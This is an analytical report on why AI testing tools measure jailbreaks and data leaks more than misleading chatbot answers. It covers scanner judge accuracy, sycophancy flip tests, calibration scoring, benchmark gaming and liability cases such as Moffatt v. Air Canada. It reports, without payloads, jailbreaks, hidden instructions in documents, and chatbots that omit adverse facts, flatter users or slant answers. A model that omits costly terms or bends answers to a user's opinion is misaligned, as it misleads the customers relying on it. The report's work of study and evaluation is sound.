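In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024), Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu made an early check of the judges that widely used tools rely on to decide whether an attack succeeded. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models with about 5,000 hostile prompts, then labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts. All four tools made notable errors. Garak had the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks, at up to 37%, while PyRIT's language-model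 judges were the most reliable.

The tools have changed since 2024, but a newer check of garak found similar problems. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories on three models and scored each reply with both garak's default judges and a language model, Grok-4.1. Most of garak's judges are fixed rules, such as searches for particular words. The two methods' verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of the replies in six.

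To find out which judge was right, the researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a referee. In the 22 disputed categories, garak's default judges agreed with it 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 agreed 89% of the time. The referee is itself an AI system, but it matched a human's labels on 93% of a sample of 200 replies. The results for individual categories include all three of garak's modules for false claims:

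| garak category | Default judge's accuracy | Grok-4.1's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Snowball" (hard yes-or-no questions that models tend to get wrong) | 99% | 99% |
| Invented software packages | 90% | 96% |
| "Misleading" (false statements the model should reject) | 2% | 94% |
| Hidden instructions in documents | 89% | 91% |
| "DAN" (a family of jailbreaks) | 66% | 92% |
| Requests for malicious software | 21% | 95% |

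The default judge for the "Misleading" module was wrong almost every time, so a company that relied on its score would have learned nothing useful about whether its model rejects falsehoods. But the table contains no evidence that false claims are harder to judge than attacks. The default judges did very well on two of the three epistemic modules and very badly on malicious software, which is a standard security test. A better judge fixed both of the worst cases. Switching every category to Grok-4.1 added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

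Good judges for jailbreaks exist. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on two collections of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, agreed with the people on 92% of one collection and 95% of the other. The 95% is less impressive when compared with the 78% that a judge would have scored by always answering "failed", since only 73 of the 330 replies in that collection were successful jailbreaks. On the same replies, a judge called JailbreakBench was 86% accurate, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false alarms.

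JADES splits the forbidden request into smaller questions, weights them by importance, and checks how well the reply answers each. The bank could check a helpful answer in much the same way, with questions such as "Does the reply give the rate after three months?" Deciding whether a jailbreak produced useful instructions also requires judging content, and it is not obviously easier than deciding whether an answer is misleading.

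A vendor can sell attack tests whose scores are often wrong. Buyers may not find out, because the documentation for the tools CSET surveyed did not cover how reliable their AI judges are.

### What a test for misleading answers has to supply

A tester checking for misleading answers needs to know the truth, what a careful reader would infer from the reply, and who that reader is. For the bank's Wednesday reply, the truth is the account terms, the inference is that the account will earn about 250 in interest, and the reader is a customer who needs her money back in six months.

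The truth is often the easiest of these for a company to supply, because most questions to a bank's chatbot concern the bank's own products. Supplying it is much harder for a general chatbot, which people ask about everything, including politically disputed matters. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that a lack of reliable answers to check against could limit how good tools for finding the truth become. Forecasting tools have an advantage because their forecasts can eventually be checked against events. A tool that clarifies difficult concepts has no such check, and people may rate an explanation highly because it is satisfying, even if it hasn't clarified anything.

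Who reads an answer matters more than a generic test allows for. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about money and health that anybody might ask. Professionals in finance and health care wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. An AI judge then rated the safety of each piece of advice, first without a profile and then with one.

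| What the judge knew about the user | Typical safety score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 (safe) |
| Low vulnerability | 5 to 6 |
| Medium vulnerability, financial question | About 5 |
| Medium vulnerability, health question | 4 (moderately safe) |
| High vulnerability | 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The advice was the same in every row. The researchers also added up to five personal details to the question so that the model could adapt its answer. This didn't close the gap, even when the details were the ones professionals considered most important for safety.

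Kempermann and colleagues call their study exploratory and did not check the judge's scores against a large set of human ratings, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Its direction is plausible, because the same omission can matter a lot to one customer and hardly at all to another. But a leaked account number is a leak no matter who reads it. This gives attack tests an advantage, because a vendor can write one without knowing anything about the bank's customers.

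### Changing one detail of the question

Some tests for misleading answers don't require the tester to know the truth either. In a *flip test*, the tester changes one detail that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether it does. Forethought proposes flip tests that swap company names to check whether a model favours the company that made it, and others that swap the user's opinion to check for sycophancy.

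The bank could ask its chatbot twice whether the account suits short-term saving, once as a customer who says she likes the account and once as a customer who says she has doubts about it. If the chatbot answers yes the first time and no the second, at least one answer must be wrong, and the bank can tell this without deciding which.

Chatbots also vary their answers at random, so the tester needs to know how often the verdict changes when the question stays the same. Suppose the verdict changes in 30 of 100 pairs when the customer's opinion changes, and in 12 of 100 pairs when the bank asks the same question twice. The customer's opinion then accounts for roughly 18 of the 30 changes.

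Flip tests are nearly as convenient as attack tests because the result is a single percentage, the judge needs no special knowledge, and a vendor could adapt the same template to almost any product. But they detect only inconsistency, so a chatbot that tells every customer the account is ideal would pass.

### Scoring confidence

A tester can measure calibration with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. Forethought suggests using such rules on many subjects and at different levels of ambiguity. The best-known example is the *Brier score*:

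Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A chatbot that gives its answer a 90% probability scores 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Overconfidence doesn't pay under this rule. If an event really has a 70% chance of happening, the expected scores are:

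| Stated probability | Calculation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 | 0.30 |

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, reports Brier scores of 0.20 to 0.27 for models forecasting real events, compared with 0.15 for a crowd of human forecasters. The weakest models would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

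The Brier score is at least as well founded as attack success rate, and it compares probabilities with actual outcomes, so no judge can distort it. But it needs a stated probability, and customer-service chatbots write "certainly" or "probably" instead. The tester must decide what number each word stands for and then wait for the outcome. A bank would need about a year to score its chatbot's claim about next year's interest rates, and it might have replaced the model by then.

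### Checking what readers will infer

Tools that measure groundedness check the claims that a reply states. Forethought proposes a stricter test, which it calls "pedantic mode". An AI system reads the reply and its context, extracts every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, and checks each one against sources. The model loses marks for any sentence that someone could read as false.

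An ordinary groundedness test of the bank's reply extracts "the account opens at 5%", which is true. The stricter test might also extract "the customer will earn 5% for the six months she mentioned" and "she can take her money out free of charge", which are both false. The stricter test detects the misleading answer only if the system generates such readings.

*What's Left Unsaid?*, the study of news previews, used a method that doesn't require listing the possible readings in advance. A model wrote an interpretation of the headline and picture alone, then another of the full article. If the two differed substantially, the study labelled the preview misleading. Three people checked the labels and agreed with more than 94% of them. That is a good result, but the researchers had kept only previews on which two AI models agreed, which removed many of the doubtful ones.

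The bank could adapt this method to its chatbot. One copy of a model would read only the customer's message and the chatbot's reply, and a second would read the message and the full account terms. Each would then work out how much money the customer will have after six months:

| What the model reads | Its answer |
|---|---|
| The message and the reply | 10,250 |
| The message and the account terms | 9,950 |

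The difference of 300 shows the problem, even if nobody at the bank had thought about withdrawal charges. The bank would have to supply its documents and some realistic customers, but not reference answers.

Many models still struggle to notice omissions when they judge a text directly. On the same news previews, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family recognised 42% of the misleading ones, and a version about 30 times larger recognised 76%. After the researchers trained the small model on examples that compared the two readings, it recognised 88%. These models were available in late 2025 or early 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

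### Keeping the facts fixed

In the JANUS experiment, both versions of each answer draw on the same facts. Giannouris and colleagues score the difference between the neutral version and the one written with an institution's aim in five ways: which facts the answer includes, how much space each side gets, which comes first, whether exact numbers survive, and how the wording presents the facts. The score for inclusion, which they call selection, is:

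selection = share of favourable facts included − share of adverse facts included

The bank's document contains three facts that favour the account (the opening rate, the lack of a monthly fee and the right to withdraw) and two that count against it (the fall to 1% and the withdrawal charge). The selection score for different replies would be:

| Reply | Calculation | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| The reply the customer received | 3/3 − 0/2 | 1.0 |
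| The same, plus the withdrawal charge | 3/3 − 1/2 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus both adverse facts | 3/3 − 2/2 | 0 |

The customer's reply gets the worst possible score, but a groundedness test gives it full marks. None of the 12 model configurations in JANUS behaved this badly. Their selection scores rose by less than 0.01 on average when the instructions included an aim. Changes in order and wording were much larger, so a test of selection alone would have missed most of the distortion.

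An answer about an imaginary health plan shows what the wording scores measure. The plan paid for treatment outside its network of doctors only in listed emergencies. Under the institution's instructions, a model called this restriction an "emergency safety net" and added that it kept premiums low, a claim that wasn't in the facts it was given.

Giannouris and colleagues also checked their automatic scores against human judgement. The two agreed 98% of the time on matching sentences to facts and 79% of the time on slanted wording. In a separate check, two people compared 50 pairs of answers without being told which instructions had produced which. They picked the answer written with the institutional aim as giving too favourable an impression in 56% of judgements on the pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 14% on the pairs with the lowest.

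Two people are a small sample, and unlike ordinary readers, they had all six facts in front of them. Still, this is more evidence of validity than most attack tools have. The method also suits deployers, because they write the instructions. The bank could run its chatbot once with its real instructions and once with neutral ones, and any difference would be due to its instructions or to chance.

### Is there a single score for truthfulness?

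A vendor would prefer to add all these measurements together, as it does with attacks. The truth-seeking study suggests that the sum would mean little. It defines truth-seeking by seven ways of failing at it and looks for a way to measure each:

| Failure | How the study measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding confusion about concepts | AI judge | Moderate agreement with people |
| Avoiding anything that might offend | AI judge | Moderate agreement with people |
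| Repeating common wisdom | AI judge | Moderate agreement with people |
| Confirmation bias | Whether a model's starting belief predicts how it will change its mind | Higher bias went with worse forecasting |
| Sycophancy while reasoning | Whether a user's opinion makes answers worse | It did |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Whether a model's other answers help predict this one | Consistency went with higher user ratings |
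| Claims too vague to check | Whether the answer helps another model predict search results | Failed |

The test for confirmation bias can be run without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model gives a claim a 70% probability before it starts to reason. Reasoning may raise or lower that probability, but over many such questions the changes should cancel out. If the model could predict an increase, it should have started with a higher probability. If high starting probabilities reliably rise and low ones reliably fall, the model is using its reasoning to confirm its initial view.

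The sycophancy result is relevant to omissions. When a user supported a wrong answer that was easy to justify, the models became less likely to mention reasons against it.

Some of this evidence is weak. The AI judge's scores correlated with people's at about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. This judge was the best of about a dozen designs, so it might do worse on new questions. The study checked consistency against LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Those votes are a doubtful standard for truthfulness because people also vote for answers that flatter them.

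More importantly, when the researchers trained a model to do better on one measure and tested it on another, the training did not help or did harm about half the time. When they varied the models' instructions, accuracy at forecasting events did not correlate with accuracy at reviewing academic papers. The researchers call the study a first step, but if its result holds, a chatbot that scores well on sycophancy could still be badly overconfident, and a single truthfulness score would hide this.

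However, attack success rate has the same weakness. A model that resists jailbreaks may still leak data, and a buyer learns little about either kind of attack from an average over both. Good attack reports therefore list each vulnerability separately, and a report on misleading answers could do the same.

### The price of asking readers

The most direct way to find out whether a reply misleads people is to show it to a few and ask what they now believe. The bank could show one group Wednesday's reply and another group a version that includes the two missing conditions, then ask everyone how much money the customer will end up with.

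The number of people needed depends on how small a difference the bank wants to detect. The standard formula for two groups, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its *power*), is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people per version, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people each version misleads, and p is their average. To distinguish 30% from 40%, the bank needs about 356 people per version, or 712 in total.

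Kempermann and colleagues paid the professionals who wrote their profiles £11.20 an hour through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. At that rate, a five-minute task costs about 93p per person before the website's fees:

| Shares misled | People per version | Total pay |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 35% | 1,377 | £2,570 |
| 30% and 40% | 356 | £665 |
| 30% and 60% | 42 | £78 |

These sums are small for a bank, and a serious omission is cheap to detect because it misleads many more people. But testing 50 common questions at £665 each would cost about £33,000, and the bank might want to repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

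The same formula applies to attacks, so a tester also needs about 356 attempts on each version to distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 40%. But in the experiment by Erez and colleagues, a scan with up to 1,800 replies cost about $20 even with the better judge, or roughly a cent per reply, so the 712 attempts would cost about $8. Measuring belief in people is much more expensive than measuring compliance in a model.

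### AI systems as stand-ins for readers

If AI systems could predict what people would believe, a misleading answer would be about as easy to measure as a successful attack. One recent attempt to make such predictions failed. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) used data from 391 people in Britain who gave their opinions on three topics, read Reddit comments and then updated their opinions. It tested whether six models could imitate each person from a description of their background and personality.

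None of the models accurately reproduced people's opinions, either before or after reading. The simulated opinions were neutral too often, and they changed more often than real people's opinions did but by smaller amounts. The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. A company that used such a simulation to estimate the share of customers a reply misleads could get a badly wrong figure.

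This is consistent with the good results on news previews, because imitating a particular person's opinion on a debatable subject is harder than working out what a text implies. An AI system can probably notice that the bank's reply suggests earnings of 250, even if it can't predict whether 40% or 80% of customers will believe it. Noticing the suggestion is enough for the bank to find and fix the reply. The bank could use AI systems to search thousands of replies for possible problems, and pay people to read the few that matter most.

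### Gaming the score

Any published score gives companies a reason to improve the number without improving the product. Forethought warns that a tool could become highly optimised for the wrong thing without anybody noticing. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that DeepEval offers as a ready-made test, is easy to game. In its current version, a model chooses between a true and a false answer to each of 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a simple program that classified 69% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. It used only six features of the answers, such as their length and the number of words like "not". Negation was the most useful clue, since the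 true answer to a question about a myth often begins by denying the myth.

HaluEval QA, a test for hallucination, was even worse. Its invented answers averaged about 11 words and its correct ones about two, so a program could tell them apart almost perfectly by their form. A model that learned to prefer short answers would look truthful on this test. As a partial remedy, Namjoo and colleagues offer a reduced, 476-question version of TruthfulQA on which their program does little better than chance.

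The newer methods have loopholes too. If the bank rewarded its chatbot for mentioning every condition, the chatbot could paste the full terms into each reply. It would get a perfect selection score, but many customers would stop reading before they reached the withdrawal charge. Forethought recommends varying the methods from time to time so that a company can't prepare for a fixed formula.

Attack scores are no harder to game than scores for misleading answers, since a chatbot that refuses to answer anything has an attack success rate of zero. Vendors know this and still sell the tests, often with a check for unnecessary refusals, such as the one SPLX offers.

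### How much measurability explains

Difficulty of measurement partly explains why testing tools offer more tests for attacks than for misleading answers. It fits the popularity of trick questions, which a judge can score without knowing anything about the deployer. It also helps explain why general tests for omissions are so rare, since a vendor can't decide which conditions matter without seeing the product's terms and imagining its customers. Data leakage is much easier to measure than misleading answers, because a tester can search for a planted record and be nearly certain of the result with almost no effort.

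Poor accuracy is a much weaker explanation. If vendors sold only tests with reliable scores, they would also have to drop many attack tests. Garak has been one of the most popular tools on the market for years, even though its judges were often wrong, and Erez and colleagues fixed much of that problem for a few dollars per scan. Vendors and buyers evidently accept rough measurements of attacks. Rough measurements of misleading answers are also available, and some are better supported by evidence.

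Some kinds of misleading answer take little preparation to measure. A flip test for sycophancy requires no reference answers and only a little knowledge of the product. Giskard sells a similar probe, but most of the other tools list no equivalent. Comparing a chatbot's answers under its real instructions with its answers under neutral ones is also simple enough to automate, but no product compared so far advertises this test.

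Where preparation is necessary, it can be modest. The bank's document contains five relevant facts about the savings account. In less than an hour, somebody at the bank could list them and mark the two that cost customers money. Difficulty alone is therefore unlikely to stop the bank from testing whether answers omit them.

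## Who pays when an AI answer misleads someone?

A company has less reason to test for a failure if somebody else bears the loss. If a bank's chatbot leaks customer records, the law makes the bank tell regulators and often the victims, who can then claim compensation. A customer whom the chatbot misleads about a savings account has to discover the problem herself, prove the bank was at fault, and decide whether a loss of 50 is worth disputing.

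### What a data leak costs

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must tell them too. For poor security, regulators can fine the company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and up to twice that for breaking the law's basic principles. Victims can claim compensation for distress as well as lost money.

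Every US state has its own data breach notification law. California also lets people sue over certain data thefts caused by poor security, without proving that they lost anything. The law originally set these damages at $100 to $750 per person, so a class action for 100,000 customers could cost a company at least $10 million.

In Tuesday's much smaller leak, the bank's chatbot told one customer another's balance. The bank must record the leak under the GDPR but might not have to report it. A class action needs many victims, and a balance alone probably wouldn't qualify for California's fixed damages. The large sums apply when a chatbot exposes thousands of records.

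### Negligent misrepresentation

In the best-known case about a misleading chatbot, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the airline didn't allow applications after travel, according to a page on its website that the chatbot had linked to. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

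In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay CA$812.02, made up of CA$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

Moffatt had to prove five things, and the bank's customer would find some of them harder:

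| What the claimant must prove | Air Canada | The bank's savings customer |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, as a business serving a consumer | Probably yes, for the same reason |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The refund rule was wrong | Every sentence was true, so she must show that the reply misled her as a whole |
| The company was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care | Depends partly on how the bank tested the chatbot |
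| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Yes | The bank may point to terms she accepted when opening the account |
| The reliance caused a loss | CA$650.88 | About 50 |

The word "misleading" helps the customer, because a reply can mislead without containing a false sentence. But the tribunal aimed to put Moffatt where Moffatt would have been without the bad advice. On that basis, the customer could recover the 50 she lost and any interest she would have earned elsewhere, but not the 300 by which the account fell short of what she expected.

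Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal a copy of them or any information about the chatbot. A better-prepared company might have won. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts.

### Defamation

Defamation law protects the person a false statement is about, so it can't help a customer whom a chatbot misleads about their account. It matters to a company whose chatbot falsely accuses someone.

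In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and ChatGPT falsely said the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed Walters's claim in May 2025 without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that ChatGPT warned users about inaccuracies and that the journalist admitted he hadn't believed the summary. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, adds that the court considered how a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have understood the summary. Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, reports that Walters also failed to show damages or any fault, even negligence.

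Later decisions were less favourable to developers. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a claim that Google's former chatbot Bard had spread false accusations that he committed sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but put off deciding the new questions it raised. Google may still win. Starbuck had also sued Meta over its chatbot, but dropped that case.

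In June 2026, a Munich court treated Google's AI search summaries as the company's own words, which makes Google liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Google plans to appeal (Tech Times, 2026, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*).

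Defamation is easier to notice than most misleading answers, because the person defamed has a strong reason to complain and may be famous enough to hear about it. The risk to the bank is limited, because its customers rarely ask its chatbot about other people.

### Consumer protection

Consumer law fits the bank's reply better. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices forbid leaving out important information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. A withdrawal charge is plausibly that kind of information. A regulator can act for everyone affected, so the case doesn't depend on one customer being willing to fight over 50.

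Penalties can also grow with the number of violations. Texas's consumer protection law allows up to $10,000 for each, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm* (2024). If a court counted every misleading reply separately, an omission repeated across many replies could cost a company far more than its customers lost. But the court could set a lower penalty, and it might treat thousands of identical replies as one violation.

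### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability removes the need to prove negligence. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused harm. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial modification can make one count as new.

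A company that puts its own name on somebody else's product counts as a manufacturer, so a deployer could be liable as well as the developer. But the directive compensates only a closed list of harms: death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. This has odd results for chatbots:

| What happens | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient follows a wrong dosage and falls ill | Probably, as personal injury |
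| A chatbot causes medically recognised psychological harm | Probably, as personal injury |
| An AI assistant deletes someone's family photos | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
| The savings customer loses 50 | No, because her loss is purely financial |
| The chatbot reveals another customer's balance | No, but the GDPR still applies |
| A business loses a contract after relying on a false answer | No, because only individuals can claim |

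The first two rows include "probably" because the directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product. A company could argue that a wrong dosage is just information, and the patient could reply that the software that produced it was defective. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives a chatbot that leads a user to self-harm as an example of psychological harm under the new rules, which supports the patient's argument.

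Businesses that rely on false AI answers may face legal trouble. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* points to a growing database of court decisions involving material that AI invented, and warns that lawyers are at risk too.

The directive therefore gives a maker of medical chatbots a strong reason to test for false answers but gives the bank almost none. It also gives the bank little reason to test for leaks, since it excludes privacy violations. The bank is more exposed to claims over leaks than over false answers because of data protection law.

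### A model of who pays

A simple formula shows how much of the harm comes back to the company:

expected cost = failures × chance of being noticed × chance of being traced to the company × chance that the company pays × cost each time it pays

The numbers below are invented. They start from one data leak every ten years, costing 1 million, and 2,000 misled savings customers a year, who lose 50 each. Each type of failure therefore costs an average of 100,000 a year, before accounting for who pays. Each chance assumes that the previous step has happened.

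| | Data leak | Misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Chance that someone notices | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of tracing it to the bank | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that the bank pays | 90% | 50% |
| Cost each time it pays | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Expected yearly cost to the bank | 64,800 | 15,000 |

Of the 500, 50 goes to the customer and 450 to staff time and fees. The bank pays 30 of the 2,000 customers a total of 1,500, so customers bear 98,500 of their 100,000 loss.

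Suppose the bank can buy a test for leaks and a test for misleading answers, each of which costs 20,000 a year and would halve the number of failures of its kind. The test for leaks would save the bank 32,400. The test for misleading answers would save it only 7,500, even though the combined savings for the bank and its customers would be far more than the test costs. A bank that looked only at its legal costs would therefore buy only the test for leaks.

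Notification laws contribute to this difference by making people more likely to learn of a leak. Companies have no comparable general duty to tell customers that their chatbot gave an incomplete answer.

Several changes would reverse the result:

- *More customers notice.* If half of the misled customers noticed instead of a tenth, the bank's expected cost would rise to 75,000.
- *Each case costs more.* With 30 paid cases a year, misleading answers become the more expensive failure once a case costs the bank over 2,160. Bad advice about a mortgage could easily reach that.
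- *A regulator acts.* A penalty of 10,000 for each of 2,000 replies would come to 20 million. Even a 1% chance of that each year adds 200,000 to the expected cost.
- *The chatbot has nothing to leak.* If it answers only from public documents, the first column falls close to zero.

The model leaves out lost business, which could increase either cost. It also assumes that companies estimate their legal risks roughly correctly, although few have dealt with claims about chatbots.

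### Can a test result become evidence?

Testing may itself create a legal risk. Suppose the bank finds that 4% of its chatbot's replies about savings omit the withdrawal charge, and it leaves the chatbot running. A customer who later sues may be able to obtain the test results and use them to show that the bank knew about the problem.

Attack tests carry the same risk. A report that 3% of attempts to extract customer data succeeded would look just as bad after a real leak. But a rate of misleading answers also helps to estimate the number of victims. If 50,000 customers asked about the account last year, a 4% rate suggests about 2,000 possible claimants. An attack success rate doesn't provide such an estimate, because it describes simulated attacks. A company might therefore be more nervous about measuring misleading answers, though none of the cases above depended on a company's own test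 results.

Advertising an error rate is riskier for a company than recording one. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose AI summarises patients' records for hospitals, claimed an error rate below 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general found that its accuracy claims "were likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that the settlement, reached in September 2024, included no financial penalty. For five years, if Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. It must also tell customers about known risks. The company denied wrongdoing and pointed out that there is no industry-wide system for classifying hallucinations in such summaries.

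That claim would have been hard to prove under any definition. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester has to check about 300,000 independent summaries without finding a single error. The number of summaries follows from this equation:

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 300,000

The Pieces settlement gives companies a reason to be careful about publishing accuracy figures, but it is weak evidence that they should avoid testing. The remedy was to explain the measurements, which a company can't do without good records.

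### How testing helps a defence

Air Canada lost partly because the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline offered no evidence of such care, and an obvious example would have been a record of regular tests and corrections.

OpenAI had more to present in the Walters case than Air Canada did in its case. Big Law Reporter's *OpenAI wins landmark defamation case over ChatGPT’s alleged false output* describes the argument by OpenAI's lawyers that the company was not negligent because it worked to reduce hallucinations and warned users about them. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, states that the judge adopted all its arguments, though this is the firm's account of its own victory. The warnings may also have mattered more than the testing. Even so, the comparison with Air Canada favours keeping records.

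A medical company also gains little protection under the European Union's directive by not testing its chatbot. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Warnings don't make a defective product safe. The company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available, but its own ignorance isn't a defence.

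Test records create legal risk mainly when a company finds a serious problem and ignores it. If the bank corrected the savings reply and recorded the correction, the same report would help its defence. The legal risk of recording failures may delay some tests, but it gives a careful company little reason to avoid testing.

### Insurance for AI errors

Insurance can pass these costs on to someone else. Until recently, many ordinary business policies paid for losses involving AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" and that insurers are now ending it. Insurers worry that one AI error, such as the bank's reply about savings, can produce thousands of identical claims at once, and they have little history on which to base prices.

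In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, arising from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers had 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force by August.

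These exclusions wouldn't affect the savings customer's claim, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. Professional liability policies, which pay for mistakes in a company's services, are more relevant. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading through these policies too, and that most clients haven't checked their cover.

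If liability determines what companies test, losing this insurance cover should make them more interested in testing answers, but only if they know they have lost it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally says that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and argues that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they add it. According to the article, standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells risk evidence to insurers, and these incidents needn't involve misleading answers, but the figure suggests that security tests alone would leave many AI losses unaddressed.

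Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers companies against AI tools that perform worse than expected, including chatbots that make mistakes. To sell such cover, an insurer needs some measure of how often the chatbot is right.

Another company, AIUC, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard called AIUC-1. Its founders argue that they have a reason to test thoroughly because they would share the losses on agents they certify. The standard requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to the copy of its requirements in *Third-party testing for hallucinations* on myctrl.tools. The test report must describe the risks tested, the method and the findings, and track any corrections.

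AIUC-1 includes both these tests and attack tests. The Cloud Security Alliance lists prompt injection and jailbreaks under security, and hallucinations under reliability. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists tests for deception. So an insurer that expects to pay for wrong answers has the customer test for them, as the liability explanation predicts. But AIUC-1 is voluntary, and the bank's savings reply would pass a hallucination test that covers only invented facts.

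### Do the tests follow the money?

If liability explains which tests exist, tests for misleading answers should appear where such answers are expensive for the company. Promptfoo's selection fits this, since most of its epistemic plugins are for a few industries such as finance and medicine. It has none specifically for airlines, although an airline lost the best-known chatbot case. The airline had to pay only CA$812, which is too little to create a market for such a plugin.

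The same pattern fits other explanations. A wrong dosage can injure a patient as well as bankrupt the company responsible, and medicine and finance are heavily regulated. Failures that affect the company and its customers differently help show which harm vendors test for. Promptfoo's general plugins cover praise for a competitor, which costs only the company, but not answers that omit a charge, which cost the customer and may earn the company money. Vendors seem to focus more on harm to their buyers than on harm to their buyers' customers.

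But endorsing a competitor does commercial harm, so this example supports a broader explanation than legal liability. Jailbreaks fit the legal explanation even less well. The attacker who got the bank's chatbot to write a scam email on Monday could have used another model or written it by hand, and a victim would struggle to show that the bank caused the loss. The bank's legal exposure is probably small, yet almost every red-teaming product tests for jailbreaks. Liability helps explain why companies test for data leaks and why tests for false answers cluster in a few industries, but not why jailbreak tests are so common.

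## Who buys testing tools, and what do they ask for?

Jailbreak tests are probably so common partly because the security teams that buy red-teaming products are responsible for stopping people from misusing systems. Engineers and product managers more often choose the tools that measure answer quality. A company can have both kinds of tool and still have nobody responsible for whether the AI's replies mislead customers.

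### Security budgets and engineering budgets

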